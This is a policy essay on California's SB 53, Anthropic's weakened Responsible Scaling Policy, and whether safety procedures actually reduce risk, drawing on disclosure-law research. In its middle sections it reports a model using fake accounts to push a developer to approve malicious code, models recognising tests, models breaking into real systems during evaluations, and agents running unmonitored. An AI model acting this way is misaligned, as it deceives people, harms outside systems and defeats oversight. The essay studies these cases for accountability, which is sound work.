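On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its new Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the danger that an AI model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. It describes tiers of capability and how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

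Anthropic announced that it would use this framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and other laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", when models become more capable or competition increases.

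Two months later Anthropic openly abandoned its best-known commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has no such promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this division.

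| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Less careful competitors | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards | Many stronger safeguards are recommendations to the industry |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Stronger security at a higher capability level, never clearly defined | Stronger security recommended to the industry |
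| Models that automate AI research | A written case that risks were acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A similar argument recommended to the industry, at a much higher threshold |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Overall risk | No regular report on it | A public report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

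Both promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival, which is when a developer would be under the most pressure to skimp on precautions. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open.

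Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or is about to, with automated research as a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI tools could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors held overall progress to its previous pace. Anthropic's reason, that such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating, is plausible, but the company is still defining the trigger for its own delay.

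### Reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do collectively. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without any, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

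Williams and Freund summarize a second reason. Crossing a threshold under the old policy could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has described that pressure from inside the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic is supposed to report how dangerous it believes its models are, even if it releases them anyway. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

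Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy research organization GovAI but give their own views, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report that admits high risk and defends the release will not draw the same reaction. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else.

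Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they point out that its old promise to pause always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than this, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct that impression.

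They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company will not fulfill. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its release added. They value the new reports, particularly for covering internal models and explaining why the company decided to proceed. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. A full outside review is mandatory in only two cases. One is when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The other is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in its governance, asks for a review. A third party also checks every year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but Anthropic limits that check to "procedural compliance,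 not substantive outcomes".

### What SB 53 did and did not hold in place

The timing does not prove that a weak law let Anthropic retreat. The company's stated reasons concern its competitors, and it had been revising the policy since 2024, before California had a law. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a more general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement that the main security standard stop theft by company insiders, eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on insider theft.

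The law seems to have preserved Anthropic's coverage of some risks that its voluntary policy no longer addresses. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of that policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as an area under assessment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, and so does Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents.

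SB 53 did not protect Anthropic's commitment to pause, because the act does not require developers to make one. Anthropic separates its compliance framework from its voluntary policy, the RSP, and under that division the act's duty to follow a published framework applies only to the compliance framework. A false statement in the RSP about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still violate a separate part of the act, but changing the RSP does not. As Anthropic said, SB 53 makes it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, but a developer can still abandon one publicly. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act did not require Anthropic to explain its change to the RSP, but it published its reasons the same day.

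How other developers respond may matter more. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use its example to excuse weakening their own promises without adding similar reports. If several did so, weaker frameworks would become consistent with industry practice, and SB 53 sets no fixed minimum to prevent this.

### The advantage of writing less down

Most research on decoupling concerns organizations that write a policy and don't follow it. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) studies the reverse, where an organization does something regularly but avoids writing a policy for it. Outsiders can often see what an organization does, so it can't easily misrepresent its practices. Avoiding a formal commitment, however, keeps expectations low and leaves the organization free to stop.

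Desai tested this on a nationwide panel of American police agencies and their policies on community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. Agencies that used the practice more often were more likely to have a formal policy for it. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures and needed more flexibility. Desai found no evidence that powerful outsiders could push agencies into adopting policies more quickly as the practice became commonplace.

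The study concerns voluntary policies at police agencies, which differ greatly from AI companies, but the motive should be stronger where the written policy is enforceable. Suppose two developers each give outside testers four weeks with every new model. One writes the four weeks into its framework, while the other promises "adequate time". A rival then announces a launch, and both developers cut the testing to two weeks. The first has broken state law unless it changes its framework first and publishes a justification. The second has probably done nothing illegal, and outsiders may never find out about the cut. The law is therefore harder on the developer that told the public more, even though both were equally careful in practice.

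SB 53's fines would hardly worry a large developer, but an investigation and the resulting publicity might. The company's lawyers can avoid both by deleting a number from a draft, and nobody outside the company will know it was there. Companies can also leave their most ambitious plans in voluntary documents. Anthropic, for example, publishes a roadmap of future safety goals under its RSP and describes them as "not hard commitments".

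The roadmap can still be useful. An organization that has to promise only what it is certain to deliver will set easy goals, and Anthropic says it wants ambitious ones that force different parts of the company to cooperate. The federal contractors who missed their optimistic hiring goals still hired more fairly because of them. A law that punished every missed target might have discouraged the contractors from setting those goals.

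Stricter rules in New York and the EU partly offset the incentive to leave out details, because a developer that uses one document everywhere would have to write it for the strictest regime. But the public may see only a summary of the European framework, so a developer could give EU regulators a thorough plan and publish a less detailed one on its website. California could reduce the problem by setting minimums for a few items, such as the length of outside testing, so that companies would gain nothing by omitting them.

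### Expertise and capture

An obvious objection to setting minimums is that legislators might choose bad ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued that outsiders may lack the knowledge to write better rules than the developers do. The history of the RSP gives this some support. Anthropic employs many of the people who know most about dangerous-capability tests, yet it has had to rewrite its thresholds repeatedly. If a legislature had written the 2023 version into law, developers might now be running tests that their own experts consider outdated. In a June proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young".

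This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against outside judgment. A regulator who could not design a test for biological risk may still be able to tell that a company skipped one, or hire someone who can judge whether the company's reasoning is sound. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry go further than SB 53. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, but California has no body that does this.

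Anthropic also has a stake in the rules it recommends. Its December announcement asked Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements" based on a published framework and system cards, similar to those the company already produced. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation if it really believes the problem is one of collective action, though they recognize that the political climate makes this difficult.

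A legislature can learn from companies without being captured by them. Building codes draw on what competent builders do, and California's legislature would have been foolish to ignore the only existing safety frameworks. Lawmakers also did not simply trust the companies, since they cited the uneven quality of voluntary reports and had advice from an independent group. Whether this turns into capture depends on what happens when company practice gets worse. A contractor who starts using thinner beams violates the building code even if every other contractor does the same, whereas developers who all promised less could all still comply with SB 53's framework duty.

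Dobbin's history of civil rights law includes an arrangement closer to the building code. In the 1970s the federal government set standards for companies with federal contracts and enforced them. Dobbin writes that the Reagan administration gutted this system, and that the remaining system depends on individual lawsuits. He also considers Edelman's question of whether the country might have been better off if the 1964 act's defeat had led activists to win a stronger law. Nobody can test that, and waiting for a stronger law has drawbacks, but the possibility gives legislators who call SB 53 a first step a reason to worry about how much time companies have to adapt to it before the next one.

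### Who will interpret the laws

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted the framework duties in any of these laws. Courts have had little opportunity, since even SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The dispute over the words "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework could give California's courts their first chance to do so, but it has not led to a public lawsuit.

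When a case does come, it will differ from those Edelman studied. Her evidence comes mostly from employees who sued their employers, while only California's attorney general can sue to collect fines under SB 53. The attorney general has investigators and a permanent legal staff, can expect to bring more than one case, and can choose a strong one to start with, so a company would find it harder to shape the case law by settling with a weak opponent. The 2011 study found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout, so on this point it predicts less deference in AI cases.

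The paper also found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe. Whether a company has adequately managed the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened is very hard to observe. A judge may well look instead at whether the developer had a framework, a safety committee and an outside evaluator, because those are visible. If every other developer has these too, the judge would find it even harder to call them inadequate.

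Courts may also rule on parts of SB 53 in lawsuits brought by employees. A worker who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue, and the judge may then have to decide whether the danger was real or whether the company violated the act. Such a case would be much more like those in Edelman's sample, with one employee facing a large company's lawyers and its well-documented internal reporting channel, though SB 53 helps the employee by putting a heavy burden of proof on the company.

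Relying on a single public enforcer can also leave the public with no record of how the law was applied. When an employee loses a discrimination case, the court usually issues a written opinion that researchers can read and other employees can challenge, but an attorney general may decide not to sue without explaining why. If the investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion ends that way, other developers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's conduct was acceptable, even though no court had ruled that it was.

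## Procedures that are followed but do not reduce risk

Strict enforcement of SB 53 by California's attorney general can make developers follow their frameworks, but it can't improve a poor framework. Even if every large developer ran each test in its framework on time, a model could pass all of those tests and then help someone build a weapon.

### How monitoring moves the gap

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that research on decoupling had focused too much on organizations that ignore their own policies (policy–practice decoupling). They considered it both more common and more consequential for organizations to follow policies that do little to achieve their goals (means–ends decoupling). The organizations Meyer and Rowan described could ignore their policies because outsiders rarely checked. Demands for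 accountability and transparency had grown since then, which made ignoring a policy riskier, so organizations increasingly follow their policies. An inspector can confirm in a day that a company ran a test, but may need years to find out whether the test predicts anything.

Bromley and Powell (2012) expected organizations that follow procedures which don't achieve their purpose to grow more complex inside, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. An AI developer that adds a risk committee, rewrites its thresholds every few months and moves researchers from experiments to report writing would fit this description. So would a developer that was learning quickly about a new danger, so these signs alone don't show that a developer's procedures are useless.

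Surgical safety checklists are an unusually well-measured example. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a checklist from the World Health Organization. Hospitals in many countries adopted it. In a 2014 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the data don't rule out a modest benefit.

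Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, replied that the staff had probably not really used the checklist. If he was right, this was ordinary policy–practice decoupling, in which Ontario's hospitals reported high compliance with a procedure that staff weren't really following. The hospitals supplied the compliance figure, so it couldn't show whether he was right. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a study of American nonprofits, likewise argues that an organization can implement a policy symbolically as well as adopt it symbolically. A team that reads a checklist aloud without listening has in a sense carried out the procedure, but not as its designers intended.

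### Strict rules for problems that nobody fully understands

The management scholar Frank Wijen argued that stricter rules and closer checks, the obvious remedy for symbolic adoption, can worsen the problem of procedures that are followed but do not achieve their purpose. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what its members do, tracing results to causes, and measuring those results. Its main example is the voluntary standards behind labels such as Fairtrade.

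A farmer or company in an opaque field may not know what compliance involves, may copy a poor example, or may pretend to comply. The people who run a standard therefore write precise, uniform rules, add rewards and inspections, and teach everyone the same best practices. These measures secure compliance, but where many causes interact and conditions vary from place to place, a uniform rule can solve one problem and create another. It also keeps people who know the local conditions from trying something better.

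Fairtrade bans child labor outright. In a critical report that Wijen quotes, small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and therefore the children's chances of going to school. He suggests that in a very poor region, a rule that limited children's hours and made employers provide schooling might do more good than a ban. His paper uses theory and illustrations to explain how strict rules could backfire, but it does not measure how often they do.

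Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, looked for the same problem in social and environmental programs at two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. One mining company and the utility mostly achieved their programs' goals. Both kept finding out what was happening at each site and adapted their practices accordingly. The other two companies concentrated on making their programs consistent across the company, and achieved less. The researchers judged success by what managers and the intended beneficiaries perceived, which is weaker evidence than a count of injuries or polluted wells. They also point out that regulators and other outsiders find it harder to evaluate a company that keeps experimenting than one that does the same thing everywhere.

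California would face this trade-off if it required outside testing to last at least four weeks, for example. An inspector could easily check the length, but testers could spend all four weeks on a question that mattered for last year's models and no longer does. Wijen thinks rule makers can soften the trade-off by looking for side effects before they write a rule, by fixing a few core rules and adapting the rest to circumstances, and by selecting and training participants who share the goal. Such participants may be easier to find in AI safety teams than among companies that want a sustainability label for their coffee.

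### Why AI safety tests are hard to validate

Ontario could count deaths, but the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address have not happened, so a developer can't compare their rate before and after it adopts a safeguard. Rare behavior is also hard to catch in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a company that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks, it will happen about 100 times.

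Developers therefore measure things that should be related to the danger, such as a model's answers to biology questions or its conduct in a staged scenario. A model may behave differently when it can tell that the scenario is staged. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in such tests, but they disagreed about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement might be real progress from better training, or the newer models might have been more aware that they were being evaluated, which would make the test less useful. The scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

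Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled how to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She explains that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but that training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She considers most of the companies' safety claims too general for an outsider to verify or disprove. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure as they grew.

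### Scoring the frameworks

A framework could partly make up for these difficulties by explaining why its tests and safeguards should keep risk low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed how far 12 developers' frameworks do this. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The study weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four broad dimensions.

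Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best single developer | All best provisions combined | Gap between median and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and modeling risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
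| Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% | 11 points |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% | 33 points |

A typical developer could nearly triple its overall score by adopting provisions that its competitors have already published. It could gain most on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. For example, seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described something like an executive risk officer.

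The second row is more worrying. To score well on it, a developer has to state the maximum risk it will accept, choose measurable warning signs and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and explain why meeting that standard keeps the risk below the limit. This reasoning connects a procedure to its purpose. Copying from competitors would raise the score only to 28%, which OpenAI has already reached. Every framework scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow good governance from older industries, but that the methods for analyzing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. Developers could therefore soon have well-designed committees reviewing unvalidated tests.

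Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores depend on what companies write, not on what they do. A company could earn points for setting a threshold far too high, because the criteria cover whether a process exists but not whether it works. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score doesn't mean a framework is poor by the standards of a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

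### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's new policy promises regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, covers models up to July 15. The report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it was unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it had.

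Three METR researchers examined this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its own conclusions.

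METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

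Why the risk was low hardly matters under SB 53 and Anthropic's own policy, but it matters a great deal for assessing means–ends decoupling. If a model is too weak to cause a disaster, none will occur whether or not the monitoring works, so a year without one provides little evidence about the monitoring. The protection from limited ability also shrinks with each new model. If METR is right, Anthropic will soon have to rely on the safeguards that METR trusted less.

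For this review, the researchers could not inspect Anthropic's systems or talk to the staff who ran the monitoring, so they were judging a written argument. The safeguards could be better than Anthropic showed. But Anthropic had good reason to put its best evidence in the internal version, and the researchers, who specialize in this subject, still found it unconvincing.

### Ineffective or decoupled

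In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014), a reply to Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn object to calling any of this decoupling, arguing that the term mixes up two unrelated problems. An organization that adopts a policy for show is protecting its legitimacy, which it will lose if outsiders look closely. An organization whose methods don't work has a technical problem that it has to solve with better methods, and closer scrutiny of its motives won't help.

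They also doubt that an organization's goals stay fixed long enough for anyone to measure how far it is from meeting them, because people often choose a goal only after seeing what they have the means to do. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its threshold for automated research show how this can happen in AI.

The objection is strong when a company uses the best available test and is open about its faults. Doctors prescribed many useless treatments before medicine had good trials, and it would be odd to call every one of those doctors decoupled. If the label covers every honest failure, then proving means–ends decoupling at an AI developer shows only that AI safety is difficult.

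The two problems are more closely related than Haack and Schoeneborn allow, because a procedure that doesn't work can still earn a company legitimacy. A regulator who sees a completed biology test may stop asking about biological weapons, and an executive may approve a launch for the same reason. If the company has grounds to doubt the test but keeps accepting the legitimacy it brings, it is doing something close to what Meyer and Rowan described, even though its staff ran the whole test. The term is useful as long as it describes a result and doesn't by itself imply bad faith.

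Haack and Schoeneborn also see some hope in empty promises. When a company publicly commits to a goal it can't yet reach, critics can hold it to that goal, and it may change its conduct to avoid embarrassment. A weak safety test could improve in the same way if outsiders can see how weak it is.

### Telling good faith from bad

Two developers could give a new model the same 500 biology questions and publish the same table of scores, but respond differently to the test's limits. At the first, a scientist warns that the questions measure textbook knowledge and that only a laboratory trial with volunteers would show whether the model helps amateurs. Her manager files the results anyway because a trial would take three months. At the second, the scientists run the trial on an earlier model, find that the questions poorly predict the results, and add a safeguard while they work on something better.

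Companies can depart from their own policies without intending to. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Some managers did so deliberately, especially where outsiders knew much less than the company did. Others did so without planning to, as they tried to satisfy people who wanted different things. Frontier developers know much more than outsiders and also face conflicting demands, so a gap between policy and practice is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

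Private documents are more informative, particularly if staff wrote them before they knew how a model would score. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the best estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement fairly summarized the best estimate but left out this doubt, which matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access than the October review, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that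 the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A company's response when one of its checks fails also helps show whether the check is more than a formality. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and they found a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that scan flagged, and found no other case as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A company that only wanted a completed search on file could have added the fourth case and stopped. But Anthropic might not have noticed the mistake so soon if it hadn't been preparing files for an outsider.

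Admitting weaknesses has some value, but it is easy to do. Anthropic's August report says that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a company could repeat such a sentence in every report without improving its tests. Admissions that could harm the company are better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, including a case in which AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

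The most useful evidence would be a developer's record of close release decisions over several years. Honest uncertainty about test results should delay some launches and permit others. A developer that resolves every doubt about its tests in favor of release, or keeps choosing the weaker of two tests it could afford, can no longer reasonably blame the limits of the science. An investigator would want to see the staff's written objections, the tests that managers rejected and why, and the results that would have stopped a release.

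Outsiders rarely see such records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that even in this high-access work, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would not have settled the matter. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions.

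SB 53 requires developers to report on their tests when they release a model, so each report describes the tests at a single moment. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual report on one model. An evaluator who returns every few months can check whether the company has fixed a weak test it admitted to at the last assessment.

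## What disclosure laws changed in other industries

SB 53 belongs to a tradition of disclosure laws that is more than a century old. Legislators have made companies publish facts about food, finances, pollution and injuries in the hope that they would then behave better. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these laws and found them very mixed.

### How publication can change conduct

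*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analyzes 18 disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial reports. It describes an "action cycle" in which people notice a published fact, understand it and act on it, and the company then responds.

Suppose a city makes landlords post last winter's heating bill on the door of every vacant apartment. This leads to better insulation only if prospective tenants see the bill, know whether it is high, and can rent somewhere else. The landlord must also realize that the bill is keeping the apartment empty, and insulation must cost less than the lost rent. If any of these conditions fails, the landlord can post every bill on time without improving the insulation.

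Fung and colleagues found that the published information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. They also warned that companies look for loopholes, so the rules have to be updated to close them.

Even getting people to notice a fact can be hard. San Francisco already scored its restaurants for hygiene, and Dai and Luca worked with the city and the review site Yelp to display those scores on Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) reports that customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants then fell by 12% relative to restaurants with better scores.

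The company may also respond before anyone reads anything, as long as its managers expect someone who matters to look.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but now customers could see the result before they sat down.

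*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 article by the economists Jin and Leslie, used inspection and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county made restaurants display hygiene grade cards at different times, apparently for bureaucratic reasons, which helped separate the effect of the grades from other changes. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterward, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

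Higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. They found that admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, using the rest of California and digestive illnesses unrelated to food as comparisons. The result became famous. According to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades, and Fung and colleagues treated Los Angeles as their model case.

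But Ho and colleagues found that the drop in illness probably had another cause. They extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and saw that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the first grade cards went up. When they applied the original method to the other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found the same drop.

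In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it did not fall significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too.

Jin and Leslie's critics have the stronger case on whether restaurant grading reduced illness. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) argues that grade cards in Los Angeles were unlikely to have protected ten counties at the same time and to the same degree. The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch, and egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and other precautions. Adding just two earlier years to Jin and Leslie's analysis removed the effect.

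They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers noticed the grades and that restaurants earned better ones. It is less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became. For eleven violations, county inspectors deduct either two or four points, depending on how severe they consider the violation. Makofske (2020) found in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that restaurants on the edge of a higher grade were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction. This probably improved the grade in 27% of the inspections where the choice of deduction could affect it.

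In 2017 the county added a penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that where the new penalty put a grade at risk, inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction. The inspectors who did this most appeared to be stricter than their colleagues about everything else, and may have been reluctant to take away a restaurant's A over one judgment call.

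Whether display is compulsory also matters. In Los Angeles, restaurants that could choose whether to post grades improved almost as much as those that had to, but they may have expected posting to become compulsory soon. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online.

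### Mine safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, requires listed companies that own mines to include injuries and safety citations in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach. The federal mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so the act gave investors no new information.

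Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners were subject to the new rule with mines whose owners were not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the rule reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 owners subject to the rule and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer or shorter inspections would not explain the drop in citations.

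The pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a financial filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The typical share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Many investors had presumably never visited the agency's site, or had found the data there too hard to use. The extra safety came with a 0.9% fall in productivity at these mines relative to the others.

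The researchers could not assign the rule at random, and its timing complicates the comparison. In April 2010, three months before the act became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a listed company. Other listed owners may have become more careful because of the disaster. Companies can also underreport injuries, but they have much less influence over citations, which federal inspectors write. Since both measures fell, a real improvement is more likely. The mining data are better evidence than the Los Angeles hospital data that a disclosure rule made people safer.

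### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress ordered American factories to report their annual releases of roughly 300 toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first national figures in 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory.

Some companies reacted before the figures came out. Monsanto, for example, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. In a 1995 study, the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures appeared. Over the next decade, factories' reported releases fell by nearly half.

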